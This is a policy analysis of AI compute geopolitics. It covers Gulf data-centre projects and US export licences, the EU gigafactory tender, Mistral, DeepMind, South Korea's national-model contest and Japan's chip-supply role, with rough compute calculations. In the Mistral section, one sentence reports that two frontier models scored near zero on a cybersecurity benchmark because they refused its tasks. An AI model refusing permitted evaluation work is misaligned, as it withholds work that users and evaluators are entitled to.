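The operator's nationality matters because governments claim authority over their own companies abroad as well as over their own territory. American and Chinese laws can both compel companies to hand over data wherever they store it. If Oracle runs a data centre in Abu Dhabi, both Emirati and American officials can make demands of it. The United States can also refuse to supply more chips, even where a local company runs the site, because every AI project whose GPUs the researchers could identify used American designs.

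Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States:

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

By this estimate, American law could apply to about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity. The figure is rough because it uses money as a measure of computing power, counts planned sites and misses many Chinese ones. Asking about "sovereign" projects may also have skewed the results toward government-backed sites over ordinary commercial ones. The search predates the largest Gulf plans, in which Emirati and Saudi companies own much of the infrastructure and Americans are the main customers.

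### What exists of Stargate UAE

The 5-gigawatt campus that put the UAE second in TRG Datacenters' ranking is still mostly a plan. The UAE and US governments announced it in May 2025 for a 26-square-kilometre site near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is meant to reach 1 gigawatt. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

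Only the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus are due in 2026. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that the first chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In August an executive at Khazna, the company building the site, said that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that officials had promised 500 megawatts by the end of the year, but later reports again gave the figure as 200. In late October it was still unclear how far the work had got, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

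With chips as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, 200 megawatts could power about 240,000 H100 equivalents, not counting the power needed for cooling. Nvidia makes that much computing power in about four days, and OpenAI was using seven times as much at the end of 2025. It would still be a large addition for the United Arab Emirates, which has around 11 million people.

The UAE has an advantage in electricity, though not because it has a large amount lying idle. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025. Running all year at full load, the campus would need:

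1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours ≈ 9 terawatt-hours, three times what all Emirati data centres use now  
5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 terawatt-hours, a quarter of national consumption

State companies plan power stations, power lines and much of the demand together, so they can build faster than an American developer waiting for a grid connection. They are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should supply another gigawatt around the clock from 2027.

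A host country would earn little from selling electricity alone. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of power costs its user about $0.5 billion a year, whereas Anthropic appears to be paying around $9 billion a year per gigawatt to lease its TPUs. To earn much of that, a host has to own the chips, which means risking far more money. Reuters puts the cost of the first gigawatt of the UAE's 5-gigawatt campus at $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the minister gave "more than $30 billion" as the cost of the whole campus, but that would pay for little more than the first gigawatt with its chips installed.

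### The licence and its expiry date

In November 2025 the US government let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That is about 88,000 H100 equivalents each, more than twice what DeepSeek is known to have. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Washington to publish those requirements.

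A July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), went much further for the UAE. Suppliers no longer need a licence to send AI chips to Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 or eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones, still need one. The rule also moved the country into an export group made up mostly of close American allies. The UAE is the only member of that group that belongs to none of the international export control regimes, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

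The American companies, including Amazon, can own chips in the UAE on better terms than G42, the country's national champion. Their permission has no end date, while G42's and Core42's expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government renews it. The rule requires G42 and Core42 to become American companies by then or apply again.

Nobody outside the administration seems to know what becoming an American company would involve. It could mean registering in an American state or selling a majority of the shares, and export lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026). The change could damage G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising that they can use its computers and keep legal control of their data. But American police with a warrant can obtain data from an American company wherever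 the data is stored.

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare such products to the 20th-century concessions that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to extract a local resource, while AI companies present themselves as bringing one. This difference probably leaves the host country in a weaker position. Oil-producing states eventually nationalised their wells and could keep producing oil, but a state that seized a data centre would have chips that would be outdated within a few years and no supplier willing to replace them.

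American politics adds another risk. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objects that the Emirati royal behind G42 secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump's family. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, used that company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In the July rule, the US government promises to treat MGX's applications for chips favourably. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive argues the new arrangements will make AI technology more secure. Democrats take control of Congress in January, three months before G42's permission runs out.

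### Iranian attacks on data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that American troops use.

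According to The Straits Times, Emirati officials now expect to spread most of the 5 gigawatts over several sites. They are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and drone interceptors, and may put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. The first phase is going ahead with some extra protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

Spreading the campus out would harm pretraining more than inference, because pretraining works best with the chips close together. A dispersed campus could still serve customers across perhaps half the world's population, as the UAE's ambassador wants, but it would be a less attractive place to train a frontier model. Every site would also need its own grid connection, cooling, backup power and air defences.

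The war has not ended Gulf interest in AI. Saudi Arabia's annual investment conference was postponed in October after an attack on Riyadh's airport, but Humain announced a larger Nvidia order the same month, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The war will do more damage to foreign customers' confidence. A company choosing between Abu Dhabi and Texas now has to consider the risk of missile attacks as well as the price of electricity, and a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the region's data centres again in October.

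### Shares in American AI companies

Abu Dhabi has also invested in companies that use the chips, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and MGX was an early backer of the American Stargate project, according to UA.News. In early November, regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

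These stakes could make a lot of money but give investors little control. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, even an investor who put in the full $30 billion would own about 2%. The political influence may be worth more. EnterpriseAM points out that Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and would lose if it were cut off from chips, and that the Trump administration has good reason not to upset a large investor in American AI.

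Some Emirati money also increases American computing power. In July the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The White House said in 2025 that the American data centres had to be at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If the UAE keeps that promise, building data centres at home won't reduce the American lead over it.

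### Humain's search for tenants

Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and, since the autumn, 49% to the state oil company Aramco. It has a similar plan to G42's but less to show for it:

| Project | Announced | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | 200 megawatts due by the end of the year |
| Humain's purchases from Nvidia | 600,000 chips | Latest order for up to 27,000, about 6,000 of them due by the end of the year |
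| Humain's campus with DataVolt at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 360 megawatts in the first phase | 100 megawatts under construction |

The figure of 600,000 chips comes from a November 2025 announcement, reported by Business Recorder, that also included a 500-megawatt data centre planned with xAI. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) gives newer figures. Humain's latest order would need 84 megawatts, 5% of the 1.7 gigawatts it wants to have in 2027.

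Foreign customers would use much of this capacity. An unnamed American client has reserved 50 of the 84 megawatts. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the capacity under construction at Oxagon, starting in late 2027. Humain wants signed customers before it builds so that it can borrow against their contracts and rely less on its shareholders. The Saudi state is still paying, and in November Humain signed $667 million of financing agreements with Infra, a state infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

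Saudi Arabia is sensible to wait for tenants, since an empty data centre full of ageing chips would be an expensive mistake. But waiting means that outsiders decide how fast the country builds and, to a large extent, for what purpose.

### India has the customers

India has a huge software industry and more than a hundred times as many people as the UAE. According to OpenAI's Sam Altman, it is also ChatGPT's second-largest market. Since 2018, India has belonged to the export group that the UAE has just joined, and it does not face the special restrictions on AI chips that apply to the UAE. It mainly lacks money for compute.

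The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission has a five-year budget of about $1.2 billion, roughly what Amazon invests in two days. By the end of 2025 it had arranged access to about 38,000 AI chips. Indian cloud companies own the chips, and the government subsidises the rent for start-ups and researchers. India has more legal control over this computing power than it would over an American cloud, because the site and the operator are both Indian, though the chips come from abroad.

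Google announced a much larger project in October 2025: $15 billion over five years for a gigawatt-scale campus in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. At Stargate UAE's cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt, that budget would fill roughly half a gigawatt with chips:

0.5 gigawatts ÷ 0.84 kilowatts ≈ 600,000 H100e  
600,000 ÷ 38,000 ≈ 16

Google's site alone could therefore have about 16 times the computing power of the whole public programme, even if every chip in the programme were as good as an H100, which many are not. In December 2025 Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India over four years, and Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 across all its businesses there. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani are also building data centres, but an Adani joint venture is Google's partner in Visakhapatnam.

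In their study of 775 data centres, Richardson and colleagues named India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa as examples of countries where they found over $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. India's position has probably changed since then, because Google and Microsoft have promised it more than $30 billion between them. More of its compute will now fall under American law as well as Indian law. Indian companies will get faster services and a better chance of renting advanced chips nearby. The government will collect less tax than it might have, because its 2026 budget exempted foreign cloud companies until 2047 from tax on income from customers abroad whom they serve from Indian data centres.

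India has more bargaining power than the Gulf states. Google wants Indian users and would find it hard to serve them if it fell out with the government. Most of the customers for a data centre in Abu Dhabi are outside the country, and they could use a data centre somewhere else.

### Models of their own

All three states have developed models, mostly to serve local languages or prove that they can. The UAE has Jais, an Arabic model from Core42, K2 Think, from a state university in Abu Dhabi, and the Falcon series. Humain offers an Arabic model called ALLaM. None of these is close to the frontier. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, had 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens:

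6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released earlier that year, took about five times as many operations, and frontier training runs in 2026 use around 10^26, or 25 times as many. The university built the first K2 Think, a smaller model, by further training Alibaba's Qwen, so the model depended on Chinese work even as the UAE was promising Washington that it would cut its AI ties with China.

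In 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national model and allotted it 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% of their peak speed, they could do:

4,096 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

That is more than twice what DeepSeek's V4-Pro took, so a subsidised start-up could in principle complete a final training run of that size. But Sarvam would have had nothing left for the experiments that made V4-Pro good, and it had far less experience than DeepSeek. G42 may now have enough chips for those experiments, but it still needs researchers who know which ones to run.

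For now, Emirati institutions are buying American models. Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, has its own AI system, which is built on a 70-billion-parameter model and draws on 50 years of company data. But on 2 November it agreed to use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate its production and business planning.

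## Europe, South Korea and Japan as chip suppliers without hyperscalers

The Gulf states buy chips but have almost no part in making them, whereas no one could make a leading AI chip without the machines, memory and materials that Dutch, South Korean and Japanese companies sell. Yet none of these three countries has a frontier developer, and the only one in the rest of Europe, Google DeepMind in London, belongs to an American company.

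A company that supplies an essential part earns the price of that part and gets no claim on the finished chips. Suppose ASML spent all its revenue from extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines on data centres, at Stargate UAE's cost of $30 billion per gigawatt:

50 machines × $200 million = $10 billion a year  
$10 billion ÷ $30 billion ≈ one-third of a gigawatt

That would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) a year, less than a quarter of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and ASML would have nothing left to build its machines with. The chips go to whoever can pay for them, mostly the hyperscalers. A company also learns very little about training models from making lithography machines.

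### The European gigafactories

The European Union has 19 public "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers. One of them, JUPITER in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world, and a second machine of its class is due in France in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But that ranking measures performance on scientific calculations, and most companies don't enter their AI clusters in it. Epoch AI counted AI clusters in 2025 and found that Germany, France and Japan, traditional leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

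In February 2025 the European Commission announced much larger sites, called gigafactories. It expected four or five interested groups and received 77 proposals for 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The formal call opened on 30 July 2026 for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion ($11.6 billion) of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that the public share was originally meant to be €20 billion.

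The terms below take the funding figures from The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* and the size requirements from ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. ITPro gives the requirements as multiples of Europe's largest AI factory, which has roughly 25,000 advanced chips.

| | Medium-sized sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
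| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money for each, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for each, second phase | Another €400 million | Another €800 million |
| Chips in each, first phase | About 25,000 | About 50,000 |
| Chips in each, second phase | About 75,000 | About 100,000 |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, gives at least 100,000 chips for every gigafactory, but under these terms only the large sites would have that many, and only after the second phase. If all seven were completed with chips like Nvidia's GB200, they would add up to:

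(4 × 75,000) + (3 × 100,000) = 600,000 chips  
600,000 × 2.5 ≈ 1.5 million H100e

Nvidia makes that much computing power in about 24 days. It would still more than double the EU's AI compute, according to Stan.

The second phase has no secure funding. The only EU money now available is its €1 billion share of the first phase (four times €100 million plus three times €200 million), according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The other €4 billion depends on an EU budget for 2028–2034 that governments haven't agreed. Fakti.bg, relaying interviews with people in the industry, adds that the public money is meant to cover 34% of a project's cost but applies only to the chips, so companies would have to pay for buildings, network connections, staff and electricity themselves.

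Potential bidders also doubt that they would find enough customers. Few European companies train their own models. Industry experts put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for inference, but the rules require an even split. This is the more serious problem, because a larger subsidy would help build a site but wouldn't bring in customers.

The Commission first set a deadline of 12 November for AI gigafactory bids. In October it extended the deadline for the large sites to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In late November EuroHPC, the EU body that runs the tender, moved that deadline to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the earlier delay very regrettable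 but said member states had asked for it to organise financing and contracts. She hopes projects can start within a year. The first phase could then open around the end of 2028 or in 2029, since operators have up to 18 months after signing to open it.

Several groups are still preparing bids. Telefónica leads one with the Spanish government and the bank Santander, and the French telecoms companies Orange and Iliad belong to another. A third, led by the Swedish operator Telia and Nokia, would spread its chips across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* (2026). Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics. In early December, Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* relayed a report that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left a German group led by the builder Hochtief.

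### Capital and electricity in Europe

Europe has plenty of savings, but much of the money is in bank deposits and national pension systems. A fund that invests across the EU also has to deal with 27 sets of tax and insolvency laws. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU funds raised 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% for American funds. Europe also has no large advertising or cloud company that could pay for data centres out of its profits, as Google does.

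High electricity prices hurt European companies that compete on price, but they don't explain why Europe has so few chips. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A gigawatt costs about $0.5 billion a year at American prices, so a European operator would pay an extra $0.5 billion to $1 billion. That is 6% to 12% of what Anthropic appears to pay to lease a gigawatt of chips. Developers can also build in the Nordic countries, where hydropower is cheap.

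### Europe's share in 2031

Europe 2031, a project that has published a scenario of the continent's AI future, predicts that Europe will build quickly and gain almost no ground. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5% now, 8% in 2028 and slightly above 5% in 2031. It counts compute by the power capacity of data centres. Worldwide, this grows from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, and European sites have almost 21 gigawatts by then:

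21 ÷ 370 ≈ 5.7%

The forecast assumes that growth slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold a year, mainly because ASML can't build EUV machines fast enough, and that European companies complete most of the projects they have announced. The second assumption is optimistic, given the delays to the gigafactories. The starting point may also be too high. Europe 2031 projects about 2 gigawatts in Europe at the end of 2026, but that would be only about 3% of world capacity if the world total more than doubles during the year, as it also assumes.

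Europe 2031 also describes a scenario in which a more ambitious policy raises the share to 15%. That would take about 55 gigawatts, 34 more than in the main forecast. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the extra capacity would cost about $1 trillion, roughly 30 times as much as the whole gigafactory programme. The forecast counts compute by location, which shows little about who would control it, and American companies could own or rent much of it.

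### Mistral and its trillion-parameter model

Mistral, in Paris, is the EU's strongest developer of general models. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded it in 2023 with two researchers from Meta. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion ($3.5 billion) at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. Samsung led the round, along with an EU-backed fund and the investment firm PSG Equity. ASML bought 11% of the company for €1.3 billion in 2025. The chip suppliers are thus putting some of their profits into a developer, though on a small scale. Anthropic's stock market listing raised more than 20 times as much as this round.

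Mistral owns some of its computers. VentureBeat (2026) reports that it has trained models at a 40-megawatt site south of Paris since early 2026 and has planned for 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. At 2.5 H100e each, those chips would equal 45,000 H100e, slightly more than DeepSeek is known to have. Google DeepMind was using 35 times as much at the end of 2025.

Mistral wants 200 megawatts by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030, according to w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026). At Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, its €4 billion infrastructure programme would pay for only about 150 megawatts, so a gigawatt would cost more than six times as much. Mistral expects annual recurring revenue of more than $1 billion this year, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*, whereas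 Anthropic takes in that much in less than a week.

In October Mistral launched Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses about 50 billion of them at a time. It trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips for roughly two months. At 40% of peak speed, that comes to:

3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

So Large 4 took about twice as much computing as DeepSeek's V4-Pro and a fifth of Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that several cheaper Chinese models beat it on Artificial Analysis's index:

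| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | $0.13 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | 45 | $2.01 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 44 | $2.00 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 39 | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 38 | $1.13 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 38 | $0.07 |

A shortage of chips can't fully explain this result, since the Chinese developers are short of chips too. Mistral's Large 4 used about two and a half times as many words as the median model on the test, which accounts for much of its cost. It did best on a cybersecurity test, where it scored 82%, the highest of any model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to zero there because they refused the tasks, so Large 4's higher score doesn't show that it is better at hacking.

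Mistral's main selling point is that customers can count on keeping access to its models. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to disable access to its most advanced models for all foreign nationals, citing national security. A bank in Frankfurt that runs Mistral's Large 4 on its own computers doesn't have to worry about such an order.

### Google DeepMind, British staff and an American owner

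Britain is an example of a country with the researchers to build frontier AI but not the capital. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. Hassabis still runs the laboratory from London.

DeepMind's sale to Google gave it computing power that no British investor was likely to provide. Isambard-AI, the public AI supercomputer that Britain opened in Bristol in 2025, has about 5,400 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. At the end of that year, Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, roughly 300 times as much. In return, Alphabet's managers in California decide how many chips the laboratory gets and who may use its models, and Alphabet's shareholders receive the profits.

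Britain still benefits from DeepMind. It taxes the salaries, and people trained there can leave to start companies, as Mensch did, though in Paris. The government can regulate what DeepMind does in London, but it has far less influence over the data centres and would have few ways to stop Alphabet from moving the most important work to California.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea is the hardest case to explain by a lack of money. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory has made SK Hynix and Samsung enormously profitable. But they can earn more by investing those profits in memory plants, where customers are offering to share the cost. A frontier model would be a much riskier investment, in a business where neither company has an advantage.

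South Korea is buying many more chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs: up to 50,000 for the government, about 50,000 each for Samsung, SK Group and the carmaker Hyundai, and 60,000 for the internet company Naver. If all were as powerful as a GB200, they would equal 650,000 H100s, about half of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. The purchases are spread over several years, and much of the computing power is for factories, robots and cars.

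A planned 3-gigawatt data centre in the south-west would be far larger, but Epoch AI lists its cost as up to $35 billion, or about $12 billion per gigawatt. That would cover the buildings but only some of the chips.

The South Korean government is also running a contest to build a national model. It started with five teams in 2025, and on 18 August 2026 it cut the field from four to three, keeping LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government dropped another start-up, Motif Technologies, despite strong results on international tests. Its model, Motif 3, had scored highest of the four on Artificial Analysis's index. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Experts awarded 35, partly for the model's likely contribution to industry, and users awarded 25. Dropping Motif makes much more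 sense if the government wants a model that Korean companies will use than if it wants to reach the frontier.

The gap to the best American model has narrowed, according to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*:

January: 51 (GPT-5.2) − 32 = 19 points  
August: 63 (Claude Opus 5) − 47 (Motif 3) = 16 points

Korean officials called Motif 3 the best model from outside the United States and China. In October, Artificial Analysis said the same of Mistral's Large 4, which scored 38. Their scores probably come from different versions of the index, so it isn't clear which model is better.

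The teams have little computing power. Each received 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and should get about 1,000 in the second. Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* (2026) quotes an official who put the cost of renting 1,000 chips for six months at 40 billion won, or roughly $28 million. At 40% of their peak speed, they could do:

1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

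That would be enough for one final run the size of V4-Pro's, with little left for experiments. LG's latest model has 750 billion parameters and SK Telecom's has about 688 billion, so the teams are building large models on a small budget. Three teams with separate chips also have to repeat much of the same work. The ministry plans to choose the final two in early 2027 but is discussing a new support system with more resources. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, justified the effort partly by pointing out that countries had begun to restrict exports of strong models, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

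### Japan's materials, Rapidus and SoftBank

Japan's role in the supply chain is spread over many companies, which together make about nine-tenths of the light-sensitive film that chipmakers put on wafers and about half of the wafers themselves. Tokyo Electron sells nearly all the machines that apply and develop the film for EUV lithography, and Lasertec sells the machines that use EUV light to check the masks. Customers would struggle to replace any of these suppliers quickly, but each earns a small part of the price of a finished chip.

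The Japanese government's largest bet is Rapidus, a foundry that eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded in 2022. Rapidus produced its first 2-nanometre test transistors in Hokkaido in July 2025, using technology from IBM, and aims for mass production in 2027. At the end of 2025 the government planned to bring its total support to about 2.9 trillion yen ($19 billion), which is less than TSMC spends on one 2-nanometre factory. Rapidus would also have to attract customers from TSMC without TSMC's experience of making millions of chips. If it succeeds, American companies can order chips from Japan as well as Taiwan, which would make the supply safer. Japan would still need domestic buyers to keep any of those chips.

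SoftBank could be such a buyer, since it has the money and the ambition. But most of its largest AI investments are in the United States. Its $30 billion commitment to OpenAI is larger than the Japanese government's planned support for Rapidus, and it is a founding partner of Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre programme. SoftBank's computing platform in Japan had just over 10,000 GPUs in 2025. Investing in OpenAI makes commercial sense for SoftBank because OpenAI already has the models, the customers and a use for every chip.

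Japanese developers have built models mainly for the Japanese language. SoftBank's Sarashina, with 460 billion parameters, is among the largest, but none of these models is near the frontier. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's list of notable models for the year included only American, Chinese and South Korean models, according to Korean officials. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to provide about 1 trillion yen ($6.5 billion) over five years to support a domestic model with a trillion parameters. That could buy about a fifth of a gigawatt of computing power, enough to train such a model but not to keep up with OpenAI.

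### Withholding machines and memory

These countries could in theory demand chips or access to models in return for what they supply. Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario assumes that Europe uses its position in the supply chain to obtain more American chips. South Korea could probably do this most easily in 2026, because AI chips can't ship without memory, which South Korea supplies. The 260,000 GPUs that Nvidia promised the country will need about 2 million memory stacks if they are B300s.

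Withholding EUV machines would take effect slowly. TSMC could keep producing on the machines it has, so chip output would fall only after a year or more, whereas Washington can have a company switch off a model in a day. The United States could also retaliate directly, since ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and ASML would lose business from its best customers.

Japan tried something similar in July 2019, when it tightened export controls on three chemicals during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour. South Korean chipmakers bought these chemicals largely from Japanese companies, but production didn't stop. The chipmakers found other sources, the South Korean government paid local companies to develop substitutes, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. An EUV machine is much harder to replace than a chemical, but the episode suggests that customers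 start looking for alternatives as soon as a government makes such a threat. The leverage is probably more useful for getting a better place in the queue for chips than for forcing a large concession.

### Pooling computing power

Middle powers could also combine their resources. The seven completed gigafactories and South Korea's new GPUs would total about 2.1 million H100e, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. One well-funded laboratory with that much computing power could run the thousands of experiments that Mistral and the Korean teams can't afford. Joint orders would also make the participating countries a more important customer for Nvidia.

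Mistral is attempting a commercial version. In August it began asking companies for multi-year commitments, which it would use to build data centres, according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM and the travel technology company Amadeus have endorsed the plan. It seems more promising than the gigafactories in one respect, because Mistral is looking for customers before it builds.

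Governments find it much harder to share compute. Most want a site at home, so a plan for a few gigafactories attracted 60 possible locations, but training works best when the chips are together. The partners would also have to agree on who owns the model and who gets to use it in a crisis. They have little practice at this. In the data-centre projects that Richardson and colleagues studied, foreign operators from countries other than the United States and China accounted for a negligible part of the investment. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a pool that matches its 2025 level in 2029 or 2030 would be far behind.

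### Buying guaranteed access

A government could leave training to others and sign long contracts for the best models, ideally with copies running in local data centres. This is by far the cheapest option. GPT-6 Luna already offers European companies the same index score as Large 4 at a sixteenth of the price, and a country that doesn't pay for training can spend the money on using AI.

A contract with Anthropic doesn't bind the American government, as its order last summer showed. A copy of the model in a local data centre would help only if the operator could legally and technically keep it running, and American developers have strong reasons not to hand over the weights of their best models. So any guarantee would have to come from Washington as well as the company. More locally owned data centres might make Washington more cautious, as Europe 2031 argues, but Washington would still control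 the supply of new chips.

Open-weight models offer more reliable access, because nobody can take back a model that customers have already downloaded. Mistral itself now hosts Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Mensch argues that this creates little dependence for now, since the data stays on Mistral's computers. But he adds that nobody knows how long Chinese companies will keep releasing better versions or whether Beijing will restrict them. A country that relies on open models also needs enough chips to run them, which is an argument for building inference capacity first.

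### Specialising in smaller models

Europe, South Korea and Japan have factories and engineering data that American AI companies lack. Mistral works with Airbus, BMW and ASML on industrial uses, and LG already runs its models in its own factories, according to The Herald Business' *Korea's national AI race enters decisive month as second evaluation looms*. A model that inspects wafers or reads maintenance records doesn't need to cover every subject, so it can run on a few chips. Some of these chips can be domestic. Upstage, for example, has worked with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. This approach also fits existing demand, which is mostly for inference.

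General models may improve faster than specialised ones. A company that spends two years building a model for aircraft design may find that the next Claude does the job better when given the same documents. Small models also store fewer facts, as DeepSeek's two V4 models showed, and they don't help much against an attacker who has a frontier model. Private factory data gives some protection against competitors, who can't train on it, but the factory's owner could just as easily give it to an American supplier.

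Specialised models also have to start from a strong general one. Mistral plans to use Large 4 as the base for its next generation of specialised models, so it still has to pay for large training runs. A developer that can't afford such runs would have to start from someone else's open model, and in late 2026 most of the best open models are Chinese.

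## Whether the largest stock of computing power decides who leads

Most of the best open models come from Chinese developers, who have between a tenth and a seventh of the world's compute, so the country with the most chips doesn't lead in everything. American export controls still rest on the belief that compute will decide who leads. Dmitri Alperovitch, founder of the Washington think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House hearing that "the single most important input to winning is compute", according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*.

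People who argue about this mean at least three different things by winning:

| Meaning of leadership | Who leads in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Having the best model | The United States, by somewhere between weeks and most of a year |
| Having the widest use | The United States in revenue and in the share of people using AI; China probably in the number of people |
| Gaining the most economically or militarily | Too early to tell |

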